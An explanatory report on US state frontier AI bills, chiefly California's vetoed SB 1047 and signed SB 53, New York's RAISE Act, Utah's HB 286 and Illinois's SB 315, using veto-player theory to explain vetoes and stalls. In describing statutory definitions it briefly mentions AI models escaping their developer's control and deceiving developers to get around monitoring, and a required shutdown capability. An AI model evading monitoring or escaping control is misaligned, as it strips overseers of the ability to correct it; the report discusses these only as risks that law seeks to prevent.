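# State frontier AI bills: why some are vetoed or stall, and whether the laws that pass spread to other states

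## What is a frontier AI bill, and what must happen before it becomes law?

A frontier AI bill is a proposed law that puts duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to limit catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. In the United States, these bills have come mainly from state legislatures. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed its successor, SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes as milder. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), a think-tank report, counts three states in total. Utah's bill died in March 2026 before the House voted on it.

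Very similar bills have thus had quite different outcomes. Knowing what each bill contains and who must approve it helps to explain why, and to judge whether one state's law makes the next state's more likely.

### Which models and companies the bills cover

Legislators have defined frontier AI models by the amount of computation used to train them, a pattern set by California's SB 53. The text of SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), first defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can be adapted to many different tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would need about three years to do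 that many. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material changes as well as the original training run, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. That revenue need not come from AI. Press summaries can be unclear about this. For example, the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, applied the $500 million threshold to the models themselves.

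Computing power is a rough stand-in for danger, as the drafters knew. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, preferring definitions that developers can apply before training starts and outsiders can check. The legislature also stated in its findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too, which could require another law.

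SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. (Summaries often misstate the first threshold as "50 or more".) The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

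A harm must fit the list as well as meet the numerical thresholds. The definition covers a terrorist who gets expert help with a pathogen from a model. It seems not to cover a hacker who closely directs the same model through an attack on a power grid, however large the damage, because a human is in charge throughout. It also excludes ten thousand small frauds, since no single one reaches the threshold, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as lost property.

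New York and Illinois use the same numbers as California's SB 53. The *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington policy group, lists the scope of SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act as identical apart from a few qualifiers. When New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the bill had a second test for models, training costs above $100 million, which was later removed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). It also measured harm by 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Utah's HB 286, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), would have changed California's thresholds slightly, to "at least" 10^26 operations and "at least"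 $500 million. It would also have counted any assistance with a weapon of mass destruction, whether or not it was expert-level.

### What developers have to do

The central duty is to publish a safety framework. In it, a large frontier developer explains how it tests its models for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it handles the risks of using its own models in-house. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes state bills as converging on published frameworks, and its examples include bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

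The developer must also follow the framework it has published. In California, a large frontier developer that breaks its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. Letting companies write their own standards spares legislators from setting technical rules in a field that changes every few months, but a company could presumably write a framework vague enough to be hard to break.

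Developers must also report what the laws call critical safety incidents to a state office. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone, and, outside of tests, a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. SB 53 and Utah's bill allow 15 days to report. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the text that replaced the bill of June 2025, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, allow 72 hours. All four texts shorten the deadline to 24 hours when people are in imminent danger.

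Most of the bills protect whistleblowers. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from punishing employees who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger to the authorities or their managers. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Utah's bill would have extended protection to every employee. New York's final text has no whistleblower provisions.

SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply. No other US jurisdiction requires this (Dunne, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, 2026). The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. None of this is in force yet. The whistleblower rules and a disclosure filing begin in January 2027,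 and the framework and audits begin in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

### A small corner of AI legislation

Few state AI bills are of this kind. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 1,102 AI bills in the 2025 sessions, and only a dozen of them, in nine states, were AI safety bills. Another 320 dealt with deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of people's images or voices. Another 33 resembled Colorado's 2024 law, a broad consumer protection act that covers discrimination by algorithms in decisions such as hiring and lending.

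A stricter count gives a similar result. In *The State of State AI*, Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) left out bills that mention AI only in passing or update criminal codes, which removed many of the deepfake bills. Of the 210 bills they kept, from 42 states, they classed 2.9 percent as covering frontier and foundation models, compared with 3.8 percent for chatbots and 11.7 percent for automated decisions and other high-risk uses. They put 5.4 percent in a separate "AI safety" category, so the share of frontier bills depends somewhat on how a tracker labels them.

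A frontier AI bill puts duties on the company that trained the model, while most other AI bills put them on the businesses that use AI with customers, which lawyers call deployers. Utah's HB 286 had features of both, because it also required a child protection plan from any large frontier developer whose chatbot has at least a million monthly users and is likely to be used by minors.

AI bills of every kind usually fail, so it is not unusual for a frontier AI bill to stall. By mid-September 2025, governors had signed 219 of that year's active AI bills, or 21 percent, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025), an advocacy group. The other 846 never got a committee hearing, stalled, lost a floor vote or were vetoed. Gluck and colleagues put the share signed at around 9 percent, but they used a shorter list, and some of its bills were still waiting for a governor's decision.

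### From introduction to the governor's desk

A legislator introduces the bill, and it goes to a policy committee, which takes testimony, amends the text and votes on whether to send it on. Bills that cost the state money then go through a cost review. In California, an appropriations committee in each chamber does this review, while in Utah the legislature's analysts attach a cost estimate. The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note H.B. 286* (2026) puts that bill's net cost at $262,800, of which $208,000 would recur every year. The bill then joins the floor calendar, the list of measures waiting for a vote of the full chamber. If it passes, the second chamber repeats these steps, and the first chamber must agree to any changes the second makes.

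State constitutions deliberately slow the passage of bills. In Illinois, each house must read a bill by title on three different days and pass it by a recorded majority of all elected members, according to 50 Constitutions' *Passage of Bills*. An absence therefore has the same effect as a no vote. California also requires three readings, plus a 30-day wait after introduction and a 72-hour wait once the final wording is in print. A chamber can waive these rules only by a two-thirds or three-quarters vote, according to a table in the California Globe.

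California's SB 53 was introduced on 7 January 2025 and passed the Senate on 28 May and the Assembly on 12 September, according to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The version that became law dates from 5 September, only a week before the Assembly vote, when the Assembly added the frontier AI provisions, according to the California Legislature's analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The bill therefore went back to the Senate, which accepted the changes by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

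HB 286 moved much faster at first. A House committee recommended it on 27 January 2026, about a week after its introduction. FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) shows that the bill reached its third reading on 5 February and the House "circled" it, Utah's term for setting a bill aside while it keeps its place on the calendar. It stayed there until 6 March, when it went into the file for bills not passed, the last entry in BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). No roll call shows who opposed it.

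### What a governor can do

Every governor can sign a bill, veto it, or do nothing, which usually lets the bill become law. California's governor has 12 days to act, but Justia's *California Constitution* gives later deadlines for bills that arrive as a session closes. These are 30 days after the legislature's recess in odd-numbered years and 30 September in even-numbered years. Illinois's governor has 60 days, according to the constitutional article in FindLaw. Utah's governor has 10 days, or 20 once the legislature has adjourned, according to the Utah Legislature's *Utah Constitution*.

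In New York, a bill that the governor neither signs nor vetoes becomes law after ten days, not counting Sundays, if the legislature is still in session. In vLex's *King v. Cuomo*, the state's highest court counted this "approval by inaction" as one of the governor's three options, along with approval and veto. After the final adjournment, a bill dies unless the governor signs it within 30 days, according to the New York State Senate's *Action by governor on legislative bills; reconsideration after veto*, and the legislature has no veto to override.

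Illinois's constitution also gives the governor an amendatory veto, a power to send a bill back with requests for specific changes. Legislators can accept the changes by a majority vote of the members elected to each house, and the bill becomes law once the governor certifies that they match the request. Legislators can also override the veto and keep their own wording. If they do neither, the bill fails. NPR Illinois (2003) described the power, which dates from 1970, as one of the most contentious parts of the state constitution.

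New York's constitution has no such procedure. Governors there still negotiate changes, which legislators make in a chapter amendment, a follow-up bill that both sides agree on in advance in exchange for the governor's signature. California's and Utah's governors can strike out single items of spending, but they must accept or reject the whole text of a bill like SB 1047. They can state their objections and hope that legislators come back with a different bill.

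Overriding a veto takes the votes of two-thirds of the members elected to each chamber in California, New York and Utah, and three-fifths in Illinois. In California that means 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members, so the 29 senators who backed the final SB 53 would have been enough in their chamber. In Utah, if the veto comes after the session has ended, two-thirds of each house must also agree to reconvene, for at most five days, before voting on an override.

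In political science, a veto point is a stage at which a bill can stop, and a veto player is a person or body that must agree to a new law. Utah's House calendar was a veto point for HB 286, and the House itself was a veto player.

Party control explains little about why a veto player refuses one of these bills. Each of the four states had a trifecta when its bills came up, with one party holding both chambers and the governorship: the Democrats in California, New York and Illinois, and the Republicans in Utah. Newsom vetoed a bill passed by a legislature that his own party controlled.

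| Bill | State | Year | Last stage reached | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | California | 2024 | Governor | Vetoed |
| SB 53 | California | 2025 | Governor | Signed |
| RAISE Act | New York | 2025 | Governor | Signed, with an agreed rewrite |
| HB 286 | Utah | 2026 | House floor calendar | Died without a floor vote |
| SB 315 | Illinois | 2026 | Governor | Signed |

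## What does veto-player theory predict about these bills?

Political scientist George Tsebelis introduced the concept of a veto player, a person or group whose agreement is needed to change a law. He used it to compare governments that other scholars had sorted into presidential and parliamentary systems, or into two-party and multiparty ones. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) argued that change gets harder as veto players multiply and as their views move apart. It also gets harder when the members of a collective veto player, such as a chamber or a party, think alike, because there are then fewer ways to form a majority for a new policy.

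In veto-player theory, the status quo is the law that stays in place if a bill fails. A bill can replace the status quo only if every veto player prefers it. The set of laws that pass this test is called the winset, and if it is empty, nothing can pass, however popular the bill is with everybody else. Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002), which extends the theory to many countries, calls the difficulty of making large changes "policy stability" and takes no position on whether it is good. People will want more veto players if they like the present law than if they dislike it.

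When the winset contains many laws, the result depends on the agenda setter, the veto player who makes the others a take-it-or-leave-it proposal and can therefore pick its favorite law from the winset. In a presidential system, the agenda setter is the legislature. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, gives the example of President Clinton's health care plan. The White House sent Congress a draft, and committees proposed so many contradictory changes that the project collapsed. Governors are in much the same position. Kousser and Phillips, in *The Power of American Governors*, point out that only legislators can introduce, amend and pass bills, so a governor's one formal power, to sign or veto, comes at the end.

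Counting veto players can be misleading because some make no difference. Under Tsebelis's absorption rule, a player whose preferences lie between those of other veto players adds no constraint. For example, when a right-wing majority in the French parliament tried to govern by ordinance, a kind of decree, the Socialist president, François Mitterrand, refused to sign. The majority then passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. If the president had come from the majority's own side, his signature would have been a formality.

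By Tsebelis's reasoning, a state with a trifecta still has more than one veto player, because it would have only one if American parties were disciplined, and they are not. He counts the House, the Senate and the president as three veto players even in 1993–94, when Democrats held all three, although he places their policy positions closer together than under divided government. A Democratic governor's veto of a Democratic legislature's bill is therefore consistent with the theory.

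The related idea of a veto point is a little older. Immergut (1990), in *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results*, asked why Swiss doctors held off national health insurance while Sweden put all its hospital doctors on salary. Swedish doctors lost because their government had secure majorities in both houses of parliament, so nobody could overturn ministers' decisions. In Switzerland, interest groups could force a referendum. The strength of the profession did not explain the difference. Swedish doctors were scarcer than Swiss ones, which should have helped them bargain, and more than 90 percent of them belonged to a single association. French doctors, split among rival organizations, still won concessions under the Fourth Republic (1946–58), when governments could not rely on parliament. Immergut concluded that an interest group is powerful when it can reach people who are able to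 block a decision. Tsebelis added a way to predict which laws can pass, given those people's preferences.

### A worked example

Suppose a single line measures how strict a frontier AI law is, from 0 (no law) to 10 (very strict). The status quo is 0. The governor's ideal point is 3 and the legislature's is 8, and each player prefers whichever of two laws is closer to its own ideal point. The legislature's ideal point is that of its median member, who has equal numbers of colleagues on either side.

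The governor's ideal law is 3 points from the status quo, so the governor prefers any law between 0 and 6 to no law. (In general, the upper limit is twice the governor's ideal minus the status quo.) The legislature prefers every law on the line to no law, so the winset also runs from 0 to 6. As the agenda setter, the legislature passes a bill of about 6, and the governor signs it despite wanting a law only half as strict.

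If the governor could write the bill, it would be a 3, and the legislature would accept it because 3 is closer to 8 than 0 is. The bill therefore shifts by three points on this line depending on who makes the offer. Illinois's amendatory veto and New York's chapter amendments matter because they give governors some say over the wording.

Adding a second chamber with an ideal of 5 does not change the winset, because that chamber would accept anything up to 10. The new chamber is absorbed. If the players at 3 and 8 both prefer a bill to the status quo, the bill is closer to both of their ideals than the status quo is, and so it is also closer to every ideal between them. A committee chair with an ideal of 2 is outside that range. If the bill also needs the chair's agreement, the winset shrinks by a third, because the chair accepts only laws below 4, and the governor becomes the redundant player.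 If the chair's ideal is 0, any change is a loss for the chair, so the winset is empty whatever the governor wants.

Which laws can pass depends on the status quo as well as the players. If the status quo moves up from 0 to 2, the same governor accepts only laws below 4, and if it reaches 3, the governor will not sign anything stricter. The status quo on frontier AI could easily rise. If developers already publish safety frameworks because another state requires them to, this state's status quo is above 0 in practice, and a governor with modest aims has less to gain from a strict new law.

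A veto is final only if the legislature cannot override it. In California's Senate an override takes 27 of 40 votes, so if senators are ranked from strictest to most lenient, the twenty-seventh casts the deciding vote. Political scientists call this senator the override pivot. If the pivot's ideal is 5, a bill at 8 is 3 points away and the status quo is 5 points away, so the pivot votes to override. The legislature can then pass its own ideal, 8, despite a veto, provided that the Assembly's pivot would also vote to override. If the pivot's ideal is 2, the pivot accepts only laws below 4. The governor then accepts stricter laws than the pivot does, and the bill goes back to about 6. Cameron and McCarty (2004) state the general rule in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, a review of this literature. The legislature moves the law as close to its own ideal as either the governor or the pivot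 will accept.

Low attendance can also make a bill harder to pass. Tsebelis looked at the European Parliament, which can propose certain amendments only with a majority of all its members, including absent ones. If a quarter of the members are away, an amendment needs two-thirds of those present, and if a third are away it needs three-quarters. The same arithmetic applies to bills in Illinois, where an absence is in effect a no vote.

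Finally, suppose the legislature thinks the governor's ideal is 4 when it is really 3. It expects the governor to sign any bill up to 8, so it passes a bill at 8. The governor vetoes it because it is 5 points from the governor's ideal, while the status quo is only 3 points away. The state gets no law, although both sides would have preferred a law at 4 to the status quo.

### Why legislatures pass bills that governors veto

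This last outcome depends on the legislature's mistake about the governor's ideal. A legislature that knew the ideal would pass a bill just under 6, or pass nothing if the winset were empty, so with full information there should be no vetoes. Cameron and McCarty conclude that the number of vetoes does not measure how much power the veto gives, since a governor who never vetoes anything may have shaped every bill.

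The simple model doesn't explain why governors veto bills. One possible explanation is that legislators are unsure what the governor will accept and sometimes gamble. Suppose they know that the governor's ideal is either 3 or 4. Either governor would sign a bill at 6 (assuming that an indifferent governor signs), which leaves the legislature 2 points from its ideal. Only the governor at 4 would sign a bill at 8, which is exactly what the legislature wants, and a veto would leave the legislature 8 points away. Proposing 8 is therefore worth the risk when the chance of facing the governor at 3 is below one in four. Some of these gambles will end in vetoes, more often when the two sides are further apart.

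Repeated bargaining adds a second reason for vetoes. The political scientist David Primo proved that with full information, the legislature makes the same offer every time, so the number of times it can try again makes no difference. With uncertainty, a veto can also change what legislators believe about the governor's ideal. A governor whose ideal is 4 finds a bill at 8 barely acceptable, no better or worse than no law. If a veto persuades legislators that the governor's ideal is 3, they will send a bill at 6 next time, which is 2 points from the governor's actual ideal. A governor may therefore veto an acceptable bill to get a better one, at the risk that the bill never comes back. Charles Cameron calls this a strategic veto.

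Cameron's model of repeated bargaining predicts that bills that return after a veto will contain concessions. When Congress and the president disagree, important bills should be vetoed more often than minor ones, but they should also return more often because their advocates keep pursuing them. Vetoes of important bills should become rarer at the end of a session, when no further round of bargaining remains. Cameron and McCarty report strong support for the model in the record of presidential vetoes since the Second World War, although Cameron is reviewing his own work. They also find good evidence for Steven Matthews's model of veto threats, in which Congress concedes more after a president threatens a veto, even though the president is sometimes bluffing.

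Congress may provoke some vetoes to influence voters. In Groseclose and McCarty's *The politics of blame* (2001), Congress and the president know each other's preferences perfectly, but voters do not know the president's. Congress sometimes passes a bill it knows the president will veto, to make him look extreme, even though both sides would have been better off with a compromise. The model implies more of these vetoes in election years, and a fall in the president's approval rating afterward, which Groseclose and McCarty did find. John Gilmour checked newspaper coverage and found that journalists had predicted most presidential vetoes. This counts against the uncertainty explanation, since a veto that results from a miscalculation should come as a surprise.

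The blame explanation seems to fit trifectas poorly, because legislators gain little by embarrassing a governor of their own party. It can still apply to factions within a party. An individual sponsor may also gain from having fought for a bill that failed, even if no legislator wants to hurt the governor.

Keith Krehbiel's theory of pivotal politics (1998) does more to explain why so little changes than why vetoes happen. Passing a law over opposition takes more than a simple majority, so the outcome depends on the legislators whose votes complete the larger majority, such as the override pivot. In the example, with the pivot at 5 and the median at 8, any status quo between 5 and 8 stays in place because the median wants a stricter law but the pivot and the governor both prefer the present one. The pivot can also help explain vetoes when there is uncertainty, since a legislature may overestimate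 how many of its members would vote to override.

### What governors do in practice

Most bills never reach a governor, and governors sign nearly all of those that do. MultiState counted 191,600 bills in the 2025–26 state sessions. Fewer than 19,000 of them reached a governor, and governors vetoed 4.4 percent of those. Five states accounted for about three-quarters of the vetoes, though roughly a fifth of the states were still in session when MultiState did the count.

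Single-party control did not prevent vetoes. Colorado (7.98 percent) and California (3.31 percent), both Democratic trifectas, vetoed the largest shares of all bills considered, and six of the top ten states were trifectas. These rates are not adjusted for what the bills contained, so they do not prove that a trifecta causes vetoes. A legislature that agrees with its governor on most things may send over more marginal bills.

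California's figures look much higher as a share of the bills that reach the governor's desk. Newsom vetoed 123 of 917 bills in 2025, or 13.4 percent, and 15.7 percent the year before, according to CalMatters. The ten-year average is 15 percent, according to Capitol Weekly's *Some stats on 2025 gubernatorial bill actions* (2025). The 42-year average is 17.4 percent, with rates ranging from about 1 percent in one of Jerry Brown's early years to 35 percent under Arnold Schwarzenegger (Micheli 2025, *How Many Bills Historically Get to the Governor's Desk?*). A California bill that reaches the governor has roughly a one-in-six chance of a veto, so it is not surprising that one of the state's two main frontier AI bills was vetoed. It is harder to explain why that bill was SB 1047 and not SB 53.

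Whether a governor vetoes a bill seems to depend more on the circumstances of the office than on the governor's personality. In *Why Do Governors Issue Vetoes?*, Klarner and Karch (2008) studied 48 states from 1971 to 2002 and found strong effects from a governor's formal powers, the party makeup of the legislature and the electoral cycle, but weaker support for explanations based on the individual. They concluded that governors under similar constraints behave similarly. If so, a frontier AI bill's chances should depend more on these constraints than on how the governor feels about AI.

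Kousser and Phillips tracked 1,088 proposals that governors made in State of the State speeches in 28 states. Legislatures passed 41 percent of them and a compromise version of another 18 percent. Governors did better on budgets, where each dollar of change they proposed in overall spending or revenue produced about 70 cents in the final deal. Legislators have to negotiate a budget because one has to pass, but they can ignore a proposal for an ordinary law and leave current law in place. The status quo favors whichever side opposes a new law, so a governor can usually stop a frontier AI bill but cannot make a reluctant legislature pass one.

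Overrides are rare where vetoes are common. Of the ten states with the highest veto rates in MultiState's count, only Kansas and Oklahoma overrode any vetoes. In Kansas, the Republican supermajority overrode about two-thirds of Democratic Governor Laura Kelly's vetoes. Kentucky's legislature, which needs only a simple majority, overrode nearly all of Governor Andy Beshear's. But the override threshold doesn't fully explain how often legislatures override. Indiana has always allowed an override by simple majority, yet its legislature overrode only 9 percent of vetoes from 1971 to 1981 and nearly 60 percent from 2012 to 2022, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Indiana has always had a weak veto power*.

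There is also evidence that legislators plan for the veto before they vote, as the theory requires. *Gubernatorial Veto Powers and the Size of Legislative Coalitions* compares North Carolina's 1995–96 session, the last before its governor gained a veto, with the next one. Larger majorities supported bills in both chambers after the change. Other changes in those years could explain the difference, but the paper also finds larger majorities in states where an override takes more votes, which makes the veto explanation more convincing.

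### Objections to the model

The most serious problem with veto-player theory is circularity. Any veto can be explained by saying that the governor's ideal point was too far from the bill, but this explains nothing if the veto is the only evidence of that distance. Cameron and McCarty acknowledge that researchers have trouble locating the players and the status quo on a common scale, and that there is no general solution. *Vetoes, Bargaining, and Boundary Conditions* (Cameron 2012) responds to a study that tested two models of vetoes against actual override rates and found both inadequate.

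Researchers usually respond by not estimating exact positions. Instead, they pick out situations in which the two sides are likely to be further apart and check whether vetoes are more common there. That works with thousands of bills, but there are only a few frontier AI bills. For these, the best evidence comes from before the decision, such as amendments the governor asked for, letters sent while the bill was in committee, or earlier votes by the same legislators. Veto messages are less reliable. Newsom usually says that a bill is bad policy, redundant or too costly, according to LAist's *Which of these 2025 bills will Gavin Newsom sign* (2025), but he also blocks bills that powerful interests oppose.

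Placing preferences on a single line may also be too simple, because a governor could like strict reporting rules and dislike even mild liability for developers. Tsebelis allows for this by drawing preferences in two or more dimensions, where the winset is the area in which the players' circles overlap. He predicts the size of that area but usually not a single point within it, because stable outcomes are rare with several dimensions. Cameron and McCarty think most of the simple predictions still hold in more dimensions as long as each side acts as a unit. But the extra dimensions matter when comparing two bills. A governor might sign the second because it drops one disliked feature, even if it is just as strict in other respects.

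The theory also assumes that a governor will sign any bill even slightly better than the status quo, but the governor in the example gains almost nothing by signing a bill at 5.9. In laboratory experiments on a similar game, one person proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. People often refuse small shares even though they then get nothing. Cameron and McCarty warn that this game differs from veto bargaining in important ways. I still expect that an angry donor, a nervous agency or a bad news story could easily put off a governor offered a bill at the very edge of the winset, so a careful sponsor should leave some margin.

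The simple model also leaves out lobbying and control of the agenda, because it has no interest groups and treats the legislature as one person. Immergut's work implies that a company opposing a bill does not need to be a veto player, because it can concentrate on whichever veto player is easiest to persuade. The doctors in her study won where they had access to a veto player they could persuade and lost where they did not, and their numbers and wealth mattered less. In the model, successful lobbying moves one player's ideal point closer to 0.

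Side deals, in which a legislator accepts a bill in return for a promise on another issue, are harder to fit into the theory. Tsebelis does not deny that they happen, but he leaves them out on purpose. He argues that if they count, almost any outcome becomes acceptable to somebody and systematic analysis becomes impossible. Leaving them out may be harder to justify in New York and other states where governors and legislative leaders settle many bills at once.

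A bill can die because a committee chair or a chamber's leaders, who control the agenda, never bring it to a vote. The theory can treat such a person as another veto player, like the chair with an ideal of 0 in the example. But one can always find an obstructive chair after a bill has died, so this explanation again risks being circular. Tsebelis acknowledges that researchers often do not know exactly where the agenda setter stands, and in those cases he predicts only how hard it will be to change policy.

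### Predictions for the frontier AI bills

With these limits in mind, the theory makes four predictions that the state cases can test.

1. A bill that returns after a veto should give way on the points to which the governor objected, and the governor should then sign it. If the governor signs an equally strict bill, something other than its content must have changed.
2. Where governors can propose wording, they should bargain over the text instead of vetoing it, and the law should end up closer to the governor's ideal than the bill the legislature first passed.
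3. A bill should die without a floor vote when someone who controls its path prefers no law, even in a trifecta. The evidence of that preference has to date from before the bill died.
4. If a bill passes both chambers with enough votes for an override, a veto should not stop it. If legislators let the veto stand anyway, some of them supported the bill only while it cost them nothing, and a near-unanimous vote like the one in Illinois is weaker evidence of support than it seems.

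## Why was California's SB 1047 vetoed after passing both chambers?

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, one day before his deadline. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, had introduced the bill in February with the backing of three advocacy groups, and both chambers had passed it comfortably. In the bargaining model, the veto means Newsom preferred no law to this one. His motive is harder to establish, because the bill's supporters did not believe the reasons he gave.

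### What the bill required

SB 1047 covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered versions of those models fine-tuned (trained further for a new purpose) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) thought the thresholds would cover the next generation of models but probably none of the large models then in use.

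According to the official digest reproduced in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, the bill would have required developers, before training a model, to write a safety and security protocol and build in the ability to shut the model down promptly and completely. It would also have barred them from releasing the model or using it commercially if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, summarizes critical harms as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

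SB 1047's ban on risky releases is its biggest difference from later laws, which hold developers to frameworks they write themselves. Under the ban, a court could have decided that a developer should not have released a model at all.

The bill would also have required developers to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year. Companies renting out enough computing power to train a covered model would have had to find out whether a customer meant to train one. The bill would have protected whistleblowers, set up a Board of Frontier Models, and begun planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

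SB 1047's penalties rose with the cost of training the model. The law firm Pillsbury put the maximum at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model just above the $100 million threshold, the maximum would be about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for the next. SB 53's maximum is $1 million regardless of the model's cost.

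### What Wiener gave up over the summer

Legislators amended the bill ten times, five in each chamber. According to MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*, the June amendments narrowed it to very large models and clarified who was liable for modified versions. They also responded to the concerns of open-source developers, who publish their model weights and so cannot switch off copies that others have downloaded.

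Wiener made larger concessions on 15 August, when the bill left the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The previous version let the attorney general seek penalties for unsafe practices before anything had gone wrong, but the amended bill required a violation to cause harm or an imminent risk to public safety. Developers would no longer have to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. The amendments removed a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its main tasks to an existing state agency. They also changed the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases. Anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning somebody else's model would have no duties under the bill.

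A few of the August changes made the bill stricter. Developers had to publish redacted versions of their protocols and audit reports, and auditors who knowingly misreported could face penalties. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* also show that the first audits were moved up from 2028 to 2026. Overall, though, the changes weakened the bill. Gary Marcus, a scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, told KQED's *California Blinks* that the final version was watered down and mainly symbolic.

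### The votes

| Date (2024) | Chamber | Ayes | Noes | Ayes needed for an override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May | Senate | 32 | 1 | 27 |
| 28 August | Assembly | 48 | 16 | 54 |
| 29 August | Senate, on the Assembly's changes | 30 | 9 | 27 |

Senator Wiener's office announced early counts of 49–15 in the Assembly and 29–9 in the final Senate vote, for example in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, and some accounts give those figures. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) records the Assembly vote as 48–16 and lists every name. Seven Democrats and nine Republicans voted no, two Republicans voted yes, and about fifteen members did not vote.

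Opposition grew even as Wiener weakened the bill. Nobody voted against it in its first four policy and spending committees. The Assembly Judiciary Committee then passed it 9–1 and Assembly Appropriations 11–3. In the Senate, the noes rose from one in May to nine in August. LegiScan's *Votes* shows seven senators not voting in May, and most of the new noes probably came from them. Few people had noticed the May vote, but by August the bill was famous, companies were fighting it openly, and legislators might have to defend their votes.

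### Why nobody tried to override the veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 with six votes fewer than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but a two-thirds vote would probably not have led to an override. CalMatters (2024) found that 170 of the 189 bills Newsom vetoed that year had passed both chambers with at least two-thirds support, and the legislature overrode none of them. One of the 170 was another of Wiener's bills, which would have licensed the companies that negotiate drug prices for insurers. It had passed the Assembly 70–0 and the Senate 38–2. Newsom vetoed it the day before he vetoed SB 1047, and Wiener did not call for an override despite those margins.

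California legislators last overrode the veto of a bill in July 1979, according to *Data on California Veto Overrides* (Micheli, 2024). Governor Jerry Brown had vetoed the bill, which restricted insurance sales by bank holding companies. Some accounts give 1980 instead, because legislators overrode Brown's veto of a spending item that February. Over the next four decades, governors issued 8,710 vetoes and none was overridden, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The governor's all-powerful veto* (2021). The website OneVoter (2012) describes an override attempt that failed by 13 votes to 22, although CalMatters wrote that legislators had not attempted one since 1979.

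The political scientists CalMatters interviewed gave two explanations for why legislators rarely override vetoes. Dan Schnur of Berkeley said a governor who has lost an override can retaliate by vetoing more bills from the members responsible. Thad Kousser of UC San Diego suggested that legislators are often glad to let the governor kill a bill they would rather not vote against. If Kousser is right, some legislators voted for SB 1047 without strongly supporting it, and the roll calls overstate how much the legislature wanted it.

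Wiener said overrides do not happen in the Capitol because the culture there is to settle differences beforehand. A California governor's veto is therefore final in practice, and anyone who wants a contested bill to become law has to satisfy the governor before it leaves the legislature. SB 1047 died when the two-year session ended on 30 November 2024.

### Who supported the bill and who opposed it

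The bill's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund; Encode Justice, a youth organization; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that wanted the bill's public computing cluster. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, endorsed it, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, also supported it, which made it harder to dismiss the bill as the work of people hostile to technology.

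Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Anthropic objected to an earlier draft, but after Wiener adopted some of its suggestions, it wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", as The Verge's *California legislature passes sweeping AI safety bill* reported. After the veto, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the final text imperfect but a promising first step.

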